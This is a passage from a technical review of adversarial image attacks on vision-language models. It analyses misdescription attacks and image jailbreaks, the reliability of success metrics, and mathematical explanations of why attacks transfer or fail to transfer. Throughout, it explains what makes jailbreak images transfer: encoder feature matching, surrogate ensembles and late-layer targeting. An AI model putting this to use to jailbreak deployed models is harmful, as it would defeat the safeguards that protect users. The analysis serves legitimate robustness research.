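PRAF-Attack leads at every threshold, but the size of its lead varies. Its success rate is 1.4 times M-Attack's at 0.5 and 3.2 times at 0.9. When two attacks are closely matched, the threshold can change which one ranks higher. On GPT-4o, MPCAttack leads M-Attack-V2 by 87.9% to 83.9% at 0.5 but trails it by 38.3% to 39.5% at 0.8. The same reversal occurs on both Claude models in the study.

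The threshold also changes which target models look vulnerable. At 0.5, M-Attack succeeded about equally often on two open models, with 66.6% on LLaVA-1.6 and 63.1% on InternVL3.5. At 0.9, the rates were 18.2% and 2.4%. The gap at 0.9 may have more to do with writing style than with robustness, because a short, plain description has fewer details that can differ. In one example from Nie's group, the target picture shows a man asleep among cats. LLaVA-1.6's description was "A person sleeping in bed with a cat," while InternVL3.5's included the number of cats and where they were.

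Both groups also report average similarity, which does not depend on the threshold. On GPT-4o it was 0.54 for M-Attack and 0.72 for PRAF-Attack. O-Attack averaged 0.65 on GPT-5.4, where its success rate was 77.2%. Average similarity is closer than a success rate to the harmfulness scores that Schaeffer's group used, which are also means on a scale from 0 to 1, but the baselines differ. Description attacks that fail completely average around 0.02, while VLMs in Schaeffer's experiments scored 0.15 to 0.3 before any attack.

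### Agreement between judges

A threshold is useful only if the ratings it applies to are reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested how much their captioning results depended on the judge by giving the same 100 examples to four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini Flash). Each judged whether LLaVA's caption for an attacked image reasonably described the clean one. Pairs of judges agreed on 84% to 98% of the captions, and all four agreed on 82 of the 100.

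That is good agreement, because two judges answering at random would agree only half the time if about half of the captions count as successes, as in the group's main test on LLaVA. But no people rated the captions, so the check measures consistency, not accuracy, as Zhang's group acknowledge. All four judges could be too strict in the same way. The main judge may well be too strict, since perhaps a sixth of LLaVA's ordinary captions would fail the test.

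A strict judge does little harm when it rates every attack in an experiment, because it raises all the success rates. The problem is larger when papers use different judges. Two judges that disagree on 16 of 100 captions could give the same attack on the same pictures success rates up to 16 points apart, which is more than the gap between many of the attacks.

### Questions the model already got wrong

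Zhang's group also tested questions about text in images. The answers are either right or wrong, so the judge matters less. The weakness of this test is that several models did badly on it before any attack.

The paper defines the success rate on this task as the share of correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. By that definition the rate for unaltered pictures would have to be zero, so the reported figures appear to be plain error rates. They can be converted. If c is the percentage of wrong answers on clean pictures and e the percentage under attack, the net share of correct answers lost is

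(e − c) / (100 − c).

It is a net figure because an attack can also turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck. For VT-Attack the conversion gives:

| Target model | Wrong before attack (%) | Wrong under attack (%) | Net share of correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 90.0 | 98.2 | 82 |
| BLIP-2 | 88.8 | 91.0 | 20 |
| LLaVA | 51.2 | 61.6 | 21 |
| Kimi-VL | 8.0 | 54.2 | 50 |
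| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 39.8 | 25 |

The attack made Kimi-VL lose half of its correct answers and BLIP-2 a fifth, so Kimi-VL was more vulnerable, even though BLIP-2 had a much higher raw error rate under attack. OpenFlamingo's 82% is unreliable because it is based only on the one in ten questions that the model answered correctly before the attack.

Nie and colleagues used easier questions and more capable models, so their baseline scores had more room to fall under attack. GPT-5.4 scored 69.6% on the original pictures and 21.9% under O-Attack. M-Attack cut the model's score almost in half, to 35.9%, although it succeeded on only 29.1% of pairs in the description test. The two tests used different pictures, but the contrast suggests that an adversarial image often disrupts a model's recognition of the original picture without conveying the content the attacker wanted. A low targeted success rate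 is therefore weak evidence that a model recognized the original picture correctly.

### Which comparisons between studies hold

Schaeffer's group complain that studies of image jailbreaks use different attacks, limits, datasets and measures of success, and that some papers describe their own methods incorrectly, with errors visible only in the code. Results are easier to compare in research on attacks that change a model's description of an image, because the newer papers share a test and rerun one another's attacks.

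Raw success rates from different papers shouldn't be compared directly. It is better to compare each method's lead over an attack that both groups reran. On GPT-5.4, O-Attack beat MPCAttack by 34 points in tests by Nie's group, and PRAF-Attack beat it by 23 points in tests by Wang and colleagues. On Gemini 3.1, PRAF-Attack had the larger lead, 8 points to O-Attack's 3, though the groups may have used different versions of that model. Using a shared reference attack therefore corrects for a lenient judge, but it doesn't settle whether O-Attack or PRAF-Attack is stronger.

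For jailbreaks, the equivalent measure is how much the altered picture raises a model's score above its score with an unaltered picture, under the same scoring rule and with the same number of tries. This comparison can be made with Schaeffer's results but not with Niu's or Lin's, which lack that baseline.

Comparing a jailbreak score with a description success rate is not valid evidence about surrogates. A fair test must compare surrogates within one column of the table above. Zhang's comparison of BLIP-2 with CLIP does this for descriptions, with one surrogate of each kind. A fair test for jailbreaks would need a transfer result for encoder-only attacks, scored by the rule that Schaeffer's group applied to full VLMs.

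## Mathematical arguments for why full-model attacks fail to transfer

A jailbreak image made on one full VLM usually fails on another, even when the two share a vision encoder. Schaeffer and collaborators have proposed two mathematical explanations. One concerns the coordinates in which each network represents its input, and the other concerns the number of pixels the attacker can choose. Each must also allow for images made on a vision encoder alone, which often transfer even though they pass through the same kinds of networks and have about as many free pixels.

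### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues started with a case simple enough to prove. Take a network whose output is a single number, such as how strongly a model leans toward complying. It turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and takes a weighted sum of them with weights w:

F(x) = w · φ(x)

Now choose any invertible H × H matrix Q, and build another network with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. Its output is

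(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = F(x)

The two networks give the same answer to every input, although their internal vectors may look nothing alike.

If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both outputs change by the same amount, whatever Q is. Gupta's group call this a data-space attack, and between these two networks it transfers perfectly. In a representation-space attack, the attacker adds a vector u directly to the internal representation. This changes the original network's output by w · u and the other's by (Qᵀw) · u = w · (Qu). The attack does equal harm to both only if

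w · (Qu) = w · u

To see how far a typical Q is from satisfying this, suppose Q is a random rotation (strictly, a random orthogonal matrix, which may also include a reflection). If the attacker can add a vector of length ε at most, the best choice on the original network is to point it along w, so u = εw/‖w‖. The output then changes by ε‖w‖ on the original network and by ε w · (Qw)/‖w‖ on the other. The share of the effect that transfers is

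R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and a randomly rotated copy of it. The copy is equally likely to point in any direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so R² averages 1/H. R itself averages zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. For large H its distribution is close to a normal curve, and its average size is

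E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With H = 4096, a common width for language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 0.012. Only about 1.2% of the effect typically survives, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction. Larger values are extremely rare. Gupta's group prove that

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For t = 0.1, the exponent is −4095 × 0.01/2 ≈ −20.5, so the chance that at least a tenth of the effect transfers is below 3 in a billion.

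The calculation assumes that the attacker's vector is independent of Q and that the two networks differ only by a rotation. The group acknowledges that real networks also differ in other ways.

### Classifiers, soft prompts and text suffixes

The group tested the distinction on ten ResNet18 image classifiers. They optimized universal perturbations to either the pixels or the activations of an internal layer. Both kinds worked well on the classifier they were optimized on. On the other classifiers, the pixel perturbations worked about as well or slightly less well, while the activation perturbations were ineffective, whichever layer they were applied to. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 version of the work, reports that activation perturbations also fail to transfer between classifiers trained on ImageNet.

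For language models, the group used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors (80 in these experiments) that the attacker optimizes and places in front of the embedded request. The vectors need not correspond to any words, so this is a representation-space attack. The group tested eight language models in three sets. The models in each set had the same width so that the vectors would fit. The soft prompts jailbroke the model they were optimized on, though not with every random seed, and almost never worked on another model.

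They then made 13 close relatives by fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on three datasets and saving it at several points. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these, often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between the internal vectors of any two relatives was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA separated the two groups less clearly, since it was above 0.99 for the relatives but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. The theorem explains this, because rotating a network's vectors leaves CKA unchanged but can make a soft prompt useless.

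Text suffixes are the data-space case. GCG strings optimized on pairs of Prismatic VLMs transferred to others, though unevenly. The group measured how much each string raised a model's harmfulness rating above its rating without an attack, so the model's tendency to comply without an attack can't explain the transfer. Some strings worked even though the target replies remained unlikely. The models complied in their own words instead, which suggests the strings did more than force the word "Sure".

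But transfer between language models also depends on how similar their representations are, even when the attacker changes only the text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* examined 33 jailbreak attacks on 20 open models and found more transfer between models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another on harmless text alone increased transfer, so similarity seems to be a cause of it. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than requests written in a cipher. In the theorem, data-space attacks transfer perfectly because the two networks compute exactly the same function. Real models compute different functions, so data-space attacks can also fail to transfer between them.

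### Whether an image is a representation-space attack

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that adversarial images are in effect representation-space attacks. Text enters every model through a discrete tokenizer, but each VLM uses its own projector to map images into its language model. The same image therefore produces unrelated changes in the vectors that different language models receive.

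The theorem itself does not support this step. Suppose a surrogate S and a target model T share an encoder and differ only by a rotation of the visual tokens, so that T's projector outputs Q⁻¹ times what S's does and T's language model compensates. An adversarial picture changes the visual tokens of S by some vector u. In T, the same picture passes through T's own projector and changes the visual tokens by Q⁻¹u. T's language model then responds by

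(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹u) = w · u

which is exactly the response of S. The attack would lose its effect only if someone copied u out of S and inserted it into T, and a person who uploads a picture can't do that. An adversarial picture is a representation change only from the language model's side. From the attacker's side it is an input change, and between functionally identical VLMs the theorem predicts that it transfers perfectly.

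To explain the failures, the argument must also assume that two projectors that agree on ordinary images respond to adversarial ones in ways that no single rotation relates. This is plausible because VLM training rewards the right answers on ordinary images and does little to determine how a projector handles features that no ordinary image produces. But it is a claim about how VLMs generalize and doesn't follow from the theorem.

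Different internal coordinates can't be enough to stop an attack from transferring. The ten classifiers evidently had different internal coordinates, since the internal attacks failed, yet the pixel attacks transferred between them. Language models also have their own embedding tables, which turn each token into a vector, yet adversarial text suffixes can still transfer between models. Adversarial images made using only vision encoders have to pass through the private interfaces of commercial VLMs, and the best of these attacks still succeed about three times in four.

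The group's earlier attack on the visual tokens also fits the labels poorly. It was strictly a representation-space attack, yet it transferred between Prismatic VLMs when adversarial images did not. It did so even though the group measured little similarity between the VLMs' visual tokens for ordinary images. The theorem does not explain why projectors would respond so differently to the same adversarial image, or why adversarial images made using only the encoder mostly avoid this problem.

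### Too many free pixels

In their original paper, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that the attacker has too many degrees of freedom. A text attack that chooses N tokens from a vocabulary of size V has Vᴺ possible strings. GCG uses 20 tokens, and with a vocabulary of at most 160,000 that gives at most about 10¹⁰⁴ strings (they round it to 10¹⁰⁰). Their images had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, and every value could take 256 levels:

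256^(512 × 512 × 3) ≈ 10^1,890,000

With so many candidates, a huge number of images probably jailbreak any given VLM, and the optimization stops at one of them without favoring images that also work on other models. This would explain why every VLM was jailbroken so quickly and why jailbreaking eight together took no longer than jailbreaking one. The group concluded that attacking more models was unlikely to constrain the image enough by itself, and that attackers might need to restrict the image or use a different optimization.

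*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* provides some direct support for this. In its experiments, an image optimized without restrictions on its form substantially raised the attack success rate on its surrogate, Qwen2-VL, but failed on other models.

Lin and colleagues found another sign that these images fit one model too closely. They made jailbreak images on LLaVA-1.5, then slightly changed either the image or the model. An attack with almost zero loss failed after a further pixel change of 0.03 in the most damaging direction, or after a change of 0.0002 in the model's weights. An attack that fails this easily on its own surrogate has little chance of working on a separately trained model. The finding also fits Schaeffer's result that images became less effective as a VLM continued training.

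The fragility was worst in the language model's early layers. When Lin's group mixed an attack's internal representation with that of an ordinary picture, the attack survived 40% of the ordinary picture in layer 31 but less than 10% in layer 11. The images also came to depend on finer patterns as optimization continued. After about 200 steps, removing fine detail did little harm to the attack, but after 750 steps, removing a single band of fine detail could break it. Optimizing until the attack fully succeeds on the surrogate may therefore make transfer worse. The same tests on encoder-only images would show whether they are less fragile.

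### Encoder-only attacks have free pixels too

The number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, because encoder-only attacks also choose among an enormous number. Take a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and a budget of 16/255. Each colour value can change by anything from −16 to +16, which is 33 possibilities, so the attacker has about

33^(224 × 224 × 3) ≈ 10^229,000

choices. The exponent is about an eighth of that for Schaeffer's images but still some 2,000 times that for a GCG string. Yet *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), the paper that introduced M-Attack, reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with three CLIP encoders as surrogates.

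Ensembles also help encoder-only attacks, despite the doubts of Schaeffer's group. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used up to 12 CLIP models with a perturbation budget of only 8/255, and success on commercial VLMs improved as the number of surrogates grew. Each added encoder evidently ruled out images that would have failed on the target models. In Schaeffer's experiments, adding full VLMs did not do this unless they were very similar to the target.

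One way to repair the conjecture is to compare the number of free pixels with how tightly the objective constrains them. A short text target may constrain them very little. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured this for small language models without image input, by changing the internal vectors of the first few tokens of a text to make the model continue with an arbitrary string. An attacker who controlled the vector of a single token could dictate about 24 output tokens in the smallest Pythia model and up to 128 in a larger one. Across the Pythia family, it took between 15 and 25 bits of control over the input to determine one bit of the output.

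Applied loosely to Schaeffer's images, these figures suggest that forcing the target text used little of the attacker's freedom to change the image. A 20-token reply, at about 16 bits per token, contains 320 bits, and forcing a model to produce it would take at most 8,000 bits of input. The image has 786,432 colour values of 8 bits each, or about 6.3 million bits. One reply would therefore use at most about 0.13% of the image's bits, and the same reply from eight different VLMs at most about 1%.

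This is a rough estimate, since Fort controlled internal vectors and not pixels. Schaeffer's images also had to work for many requests. If the 416 AdvBench replies were unrelated strings of 20 tokens, dictating all of them would take about 3.3 million bits, more than half the bits in the image. But the replies all begin with "Sure" and restate the request, so the image mainly has to make the model comply, and the prompt supplies most of the rest.

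A feature target can impose many more conditions. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 outputs 576 × 1024 = 589,824 numbers for a picture with 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 colour values. Matching all the patch features of a target picture exactly would therefore impose more conditions than there are values to adjust, and in general only the target picture itself would satisfy them. Actual attacks aim for an approximate match. M-Attack compares only whole-image vectors of several hundred numbers or more, but it tries to match them on every random crop and on three encoders, which adds many conditions.

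The repair helps explain the difference between the two kinds of attack, but the number of conditions doesn't fully explain it. When Mei's group replaced an ordinary CLIP encoder with an adversarially trained one, transfer to MiniGPT-4 improved greatly, even though the architecture and the number of features stayed the same. So it must also matter whether the conditions have the same meaning in other models.

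### Two VLMs that share an encoder

Suppose, for example, that VLMs A and B share an encoder that outputs just two features, z₁ and z₂. Ordinary pictures of buses have features near (0, 0), and ordinary pictures of cats have features near (2, 2). A uses only z₁ and describes a cat when z₁ is above 1. B does the same with z₂. Both models therefore give the same answer on every ordinary picture of a bus or cat, so testing them on such pictures would not reveal that they use different features.

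An attacker wants a picture of a bus to produce the answer "cat". Let A give this answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(1 − z₁)), and B with the same formula in z₂. The losses of a full-model attack are then

ℓ_A = log(1 + e^(1 − z₁)) and ℓ_B = log(1 + e^(1 − z₂))

At the clean picture, (0, 0), the gradient of ℓ_A is (−0.73, 0) and that of ℓ_B is (0, −0.73). The gradients are orthogonal. If the attack on A moves the features by a small amount s in its preferred direction, (1, 0), then ℓ_A falls by about 0.73s. The change in ℓ_B is, to first order,

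∇ℓ_B · (s, 0) = 0

The attack makes progress on A and none on B, even though the two models receive exactly the same features.

An encoder-only attack would move the features toward those of a real cat picture. The table compares the attacks after each has moved the features a total distance of 1.5.

| Picture | Features | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bus | (0, 0) | bus | bus |
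| Ordinary cat | (2, 2) | cat | cat |
| Bus after a full-model attack on A | (1.5, 0) | cat | bus |
| Bus after an encoder-only attack | (1.06, 1.06) | cat | cat |

The full-model attack moves the features to a point where no ordinary picture lies and where the two models' outputs have never had to agree. The encoder-only attack moves them toward a point where the outputs already agree, but it has a weaker effect on A. If the features could move by only 1.2, the full-model attack would still fool A, but the encoder-only attack would stop at (0.85, 0.85) and fool neither model. A full-model attack can therefore be stronger on its own surrogate and still transfer worse.

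If the match is perfect, the conclusion needs no assumption about how the rest of the model works. Let xₜ be the target picture. If f(x + δ) = f(xₜ), then

L(M(f(x + δ)), prompt) = L(M(f(xₜ)), prompt)

for every projector M and every language model L. Any VLM built on that encoder must treat the altered picture as it treats the real target picture, because its later parts can't tell the two apart. The match has to include all the features the VLM uses, which for LLaVA means the patch tokens, and real attacks achieve it only in part.

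The example also reproduces several results from Schaeffer's experiments. An attack on A and B together would move both features and fool both models, but a third VLM that relies on a feature z₃ would be unaffected. With thousands of features, eight models can each have their own direction without interfering with one another. Attacking all eight together would then be about as easy as attacking one, and the attack would still fail on a ninth. Two VLMs with nearly identical training would have gradients that point in similar directions, so an attack on one would partly work on the other.

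This argument describes a possible mechanism and relies on two simplifications. The first is that the gradients are exactly orthogonal. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, by the same calculation that gave 0.012 for H = 4096, but the gradients of real VLMs may well be related because the models learn similar tasks from similar data.

The other simplification is that pixels can move the two features independently. An attacker changes pixels, and the encoder determines how the features follow. Let J = ∂z/∂δ be the encoder's derivative. A gradient step on A with step size η changes B's loss by

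−η ∇ℓ_B · (JJᵀ∇ℓ_A)

This is zero in the example only if the off-diagonal entries of JJᵀ are zero. If its diagonal entries are 1 and its off-diagonal entries are c, a step on A has c times as much effect on B as on A. A positive c would give some transfer even with orthogonal gradients, and a negative c would make B more likely to answer correctly.

The argument favours encoder-only attacks only for false descriptions, since a jailbreak has no real target picture whose features the attacker could copy.

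### When the encoders differ

A commercial VLM probably doesn't contain the attacker's exact encoder, so the argument must also assume that if an image's embedding is close to the target's under the surrogate's encoder f, it is also close under the target model's encoder f̃. Zhang and colleagues divide the transfer of encoder-only attacks into two steps, and this is the first.

A difference in coordinates would do no harm here. If f̃(x) = Qf(x) for some rotation Q, then

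‖f̃(x + δ) − f̃(xₜ)‖ = ‖Q(f(x + δ) − f(xₜ))‖ = ‖f(x + δ) − f(xₜ)‖

because rotations preserve distances. An image that matches the target picture in one encoder would match it equally well in the other. The rotation that ruins a soft prompt leaves this attack untouched.

There is evidence that real encoders are related in roughly this way. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026; led by a different Gupta) compared OpenAI's CLIP with three other models trained on images and text: SigLIP, FLAVA and a CLIP model trained on different data. The cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same picture was near zero, but it rose to about 0.8 to 0.9 after the group fitted a single rotation and corrected for the difference between the models' average vectors. The same rotation, fitted only on pictures, also aligned the models'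 text vectors.

They also give a theoretical reason. Under certain assumptions about the training data, the ideal similarity score for a picture x and a text y is

log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] + constant

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. It depends on the data and not on the network, so two well-trained models should give nearly the same scores. With g and g̃ for the text encoders, that means f(x) · g(y) = f̃(x) · g̃(y). If this holds for enough different texts, it forces f̃(x) = Af(x) for some matrix A. The models also scale all their vectors to length 1, so A can't stretch any of them, and with sufficiently varied pictures it must preserve all lengths and angles.

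That result concerns ordinary pictures and whole-image vectors. An adversarial picture is deliberately optimised to produce an unusual response from one encoder, so the relationship is most likely to break down for such pictures. In a preliminary test, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports a success rate of 82% on CLIP ViT-L/14 but only 39% to 52% on three other encoders. Random crops and ensembles may help by favouring changes for which the relationship still roughly holds.

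Mei and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the images they made on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL barely transferred. They plotted patch features from these two encoders and from LLaVA's, and found three widely separated clusters. They suggest that perturbations made on one encoder are therefore orthogonal or irrelevant to the features of the others. But encoders that differed only by a rotation could also form separate clusters, and a feature-matching image would transfer perfectly between them. To test the explanation, one would have to fit the best rotation between the encoders on ordinary images and then check whether it still holds for adversarial ones.

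## Measurements of how models represent the same image

Mei and colleagues' plot of patch features couldn't show whether two encoders were unrelated or just rotated copies of each other. Two similarity scores help tell these cases apart. Cosine similarity compares the vectors two models compute for the same picture, while CKA compares how they arrange a whole set of pictures.

### Cosine similarity and CKA on four pictures

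Suppose that three models each compute two features for the same four pictures:

| Picture | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat by day | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Cat at night | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Bus by day | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Bus at night | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees. Each of B's vectors is at right angles to A's vector for the same picture, so their cosine similarity is 0. But the rotation keeps all the distances between pictures, so in both models the two cats are 2 apart and each cat is 4 away from the bus at the same time of day. In model C the two cats are 4 apart and each is only 2 away from the bus at the same time of day, so C groups the pictures mainly by time of day, while A groups them mainly by object. Even so, C's vectors point in roughly the same directions as A's, with a cosine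 similarity of 4/5 = 0.8 for every picture.

To compute CKA, put one model's features in a matrix X and the other's in Y, with one row per picture, and subtract the average from each column (the columns above already average zero). Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For A and B this gives exactly 1. For A and C, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 4 and 16, and YᵀX has 8 and 8, so

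CKA = (64 + 64) / (√272 · √272) ≈ 0.47

The two scores therefore rank the pairs in opposite orders. CKA is unchanged by rotating the features or rescaling them all by the same factor, but it changes when one feature is stretched relative to another. An older measure, canonical correlation analysis, is unchanged by any invertible linear map. According to *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (2024), this often makes it hard to measure meaningful similarity. Canonical correlation analysis would rate A and C as identical, because C only halves A's first feature and doubles the second.

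By the rotation theorem, rotating a model's representations can defeat an attack that inserts a vector into the model, but it does not weaken an adversarial image. A low cosine similarity between two models' representations is therefore weak evidence that adversarial images will fail to transfer between them.

A high CKA doesn't guarantee transfer either. The formula squares the variances of the features, so a feature that varies a tenth as much as the main one contributes about 1/10,000 as much to the sums. Two models could use such a feature in entirely different ways and still score close to 1, and an attack might depend on that feature.

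### Three points inside a VLM

Gupta and colleagues compared VLMs on 100 images from CIFAR-10. They took the patch features from the vision encoder, the visual tokens after the projector, and a vector from the final layer of the language model. They compared only VLMs with the same hidden width, which cosine similarity requires but CKA does not.

They found no pair of VLMs with similar representations after the projector. In the final layer, VLMs built on the same language model were highly similar again. If two of these VLMs share a frozen encoder, any difference after the projector must come from the projector.

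The finding that no pair is similar depends on the choice of score. According to the caption of the group's similarity charts in the appendix, CKA after the projector is high for some groups of models. The finding therefore rests mainly on cosine similarity, which a rotation alone could lower. The caption also describes CKA in the final layer as perfect for all the language models, apparently including pairs with different language models.

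One reason to distrust the high CKA scores is that the formula in the group's appendix doesn't subtract the averages. If models A and C each had a third feature that was 5 for every picture, that feature would carry no information about the pictures, and the proper CKA would stay at 0.47. Without the subtraction, the score would rise to 0.99. If the group's code follows the printed formula, any large component that all pictures share could produce a near-perfect score. This could also have inflated the CKA scores of up to 0.99 that the group found for independently developed language models.

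The other reason is the small number of pictures. When a model has thousands of features, the vectors for different pictures can be nearly at right angles to each other, and then every model's table of dot products looks much the same. Two sets of 4,096 random features would have a CKA of about 4096 / (4096 + 100) ≈ 0.98 on 100 pictures. Real features are far from random, so their bias is smaller, but it can still matter. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) uses a corrected version of CKA for its own comparisons on 100 samples.

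The renewed agreement in the final layer may also arise simply because that layer is used to predict the next word, and two VLMs with the same language model and prompt will often begin their answers the same way. Their final-layer vectors could then be similar even if the models had processed the image quite differently in earlier layers.

A better test of the projectors would be to fit the best rotation between two models' visual tokens on some ordinary pictures, then apply it to others and measure cosine similarity. If the similarity rose as sharply as it did when Gupta, Kansal and colleagues tried this on CLIP-type encoders, the projectors would differ mainly in their coordinate systems, and something else would have to explain why image attacks fail.

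### Perturbations that skip the projector

Gupta's group found that the visual tokens of different VLMs are dissimilar, yet noise optimized directly on those tokens transferred. These findings are hard to reconcile. The group concludes that the projector changes the representations too much for image attacks to transfer, but that the language models are similar enough to allow transfer. But if dissimilar representations prevent transfer, attacks on the visual tokens should have failed too. According to the paper's abstract, these attacks transfer when VLMs are sufficiently aligned just after the projector, but according to the main text, no pair is similar there.

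Knowing which pairs were tested might settle the question, but neither the text nor the appendix lists them. The noise must fit the target model's visual tokens, so the VLMs in each pair must have had the same hidden width. VLMs built on the same language model always have the same hidden width, so at least some of the pairs probably shared a language model.

A shared language model would remove most of the conflict. The surrogate computes Lₛ(Mₛ(z) + u, prompt) and the target computes Lₜ(Mₜ(z) + u, prompt), where L is the language model, M is the projector, z is the encoder's features and u is the noise. The similarity scores compare Mₛ(z) with Mₜ(z), the tokens that the projectors produce for an ordinary picture, but transfer depends more on whether the two language models respond similarly to u. Two fine-tuned copies of Vicuna probably do, just as the close relatives of Llama 3 responded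 similarly to soft prompts. The noise may also have been large enough to overwhelm the ordinary tokens, since the group followed Schaeffer's method, which sets no perturbation budget.

The result would be much more surprising if the pairs had different language models, because the group's soft prompts almost never transferred between independently developed language models. It would then be evidence that training on images makes language models respond more similarly to visual tokens.

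In either case, the transfer suggests that the language models were not the main obstacle for these pairs. It is weaker evidence that the projector was, because skipping the projector also skips the encoder and removes the requirement that some picture can produce the altered tokens. In a VLM the size of LLaVA-1.5 7B, the visual tokens contain 576 × 4096 ≈ 2.4 million numbers, but the picture has only 338,688 colour values. Most arrays of visual tokens therefore correspond to no picture, and the noise that transfers so well may be among them.

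Researchers could test the projector's role with a picture that jailbreaks the surrogate and fails on the target model. They would record how the picture changes the surrogate's visual tokens,

u = Mₛ(f(x + δ)) − Mₛ(f(x))

and add this change directly to the target model's tokens for the clean picture. If the target model then complied, its language model would be vulnerable to the attack, and the projector must have failed to reproduce the change. If it still refused, the projector would not be the only obstacle. The test would use a change that a real picture causes, which the existing experiment does not.

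*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* describes the changes that one picture causes in different VLMs as geometrically orthogonal, and reports that aligning the representations restores the transfer of image jailbreaks. The 2025 paper's measurements don't establish either point, because they compare the tokens of ordinary pictures rather than the changes that an attack causes, and the attack on visual tokens leaves both projectors unchanged.

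### Late layers of CLIP and two target models

For encoder-only attacks, the relevant measurement is how closely the surrogate's features match those of the target model's encoder. Nie and colleagues measured this while designing O-Attack. They ran 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO through two of their surrogates, CLIP-B/16 and the much larger CLIP-G/14, and through two open target models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, then computed CKA between the last five layers of the encoders. Their formula subtracts averages, and using 1,000 images rather than 100 reduces the small-sample bias.

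Within one encoder, layers near the output often had similarity scores above 0.9 with each other. High similarity extended over a broader range of layers in CLIP-G/14. Between CLIP's image and text encoders, several pairs of earlier layers matched at least as well as the two final layers, even though training directly aligns only the final outputs.

The comparison between surrogates and target models matters most for transfer. Their similarity did not peak at the final layers. Between CLIP-G/14 and InternVL-3.5, for example, some pairs of slightly earlier layers were more similar than the final pair. This may be because CLIP's last layer specializes in matching whole captions, while an encoder inside a VLM has to serve a language model that processes individual patches.

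This was part of the group's reason for matching several late layers in O-Attack instead of only the last. However, they chose the layers by comparing each one with the final layer of the same encoder rather than with a target model. For CLIP-G/14, the chosen range also includes earlier layers than the five they had compared with LLaVA and InternVL.

The group's ablation comes closer to a causal test. It compared two versions of O-Attack without dropout, one matching only the last visual layer and the other matching a range of late visual layers. The average success rate on six commercial models was 60.7% with the last layer alone and 71.2% with the range. The range had a higher success rate on every model except Qwen 3.5, where both versions reached 76%.

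Using more layers clearly helped, but greater similarity to the target model may not be the reason. Matching several layers at once could reduce overfitting, as adding surrogates does, even if the extra layers resemble nothing in the target. The ablation also used different target models from the CKA comparison, so it can't show whether attack success rises with CKA similarity.

One could separate these explanations by attacking a single CLIP layer at a time and testing the images on LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. This keeps the number of layers constant, so if similarity explains transfer, attacks on layers more similar to the target model's encoder should succeed more often. Two surrogates and two target models make only four pairs, so a convincing result would need many more encoders.

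### Which parts of the picture matter

CKA treats each image as one point in a set and ignores where in the image the information lies. To test whether different models rely on the same patches, Zhang and colleagues mapped how much attention each model gives to each patch, took the top 20% of patches in each map, and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. They also made maps with Grad-ECLIP, which uses a caption and CLIP's gradients to find the patches that best support the caption.

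The third column below gives the share of one map's top patches that are also among the other's, calculated from the overlap score J as 2J / (1 + J).

| Maps compared | Overlap score | Top patches in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 | 20% | 0.03 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 | 20% | 0.02 |
| LLaVA and Grad-ECLIP | 0.223 | 36% | 0.33 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.156 | 27% | 0.16 |
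| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.095 | 17% | −0.07 |
| SigLIP and Grad-ECLIP | 0.164 | 28% | 0.21 |

Two random choices of 20% of the patches would share 20% of their patches, giving an overlap score of about 0.111. CLIP's attention therefore predicts LLaVA's no better than chance. The text-conditioned map does better, but almost two thirds of its top patches are not among LLaVA's.

The group concludes that models rely on inconsistent visual evidence. But the chance-level score for CLIP ViT-L/14 is odd, because LLaVA gets all its visual information from an encoder of that type. LLaVA's language model may select different patches from the ones CLIP emphasizes. However, Grad-ECLIP's map also comes from CLIP and agrees with LLaVA much better, so part of the mismatch may arise because attention is a poor measure of which patches matter.

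The overlap scores also don't predict which surrogate works better. The two CLIP encoders have almost the same overlap with LLaVA, but Dong and colleagues' attack succeeded on 38.4% of images with ViT-L/14 and 21.0% with ViT-B/16. Zhang's own attack shows a similar gap. The similarity of the features themselves evidently matters in a way these maps don't capture.

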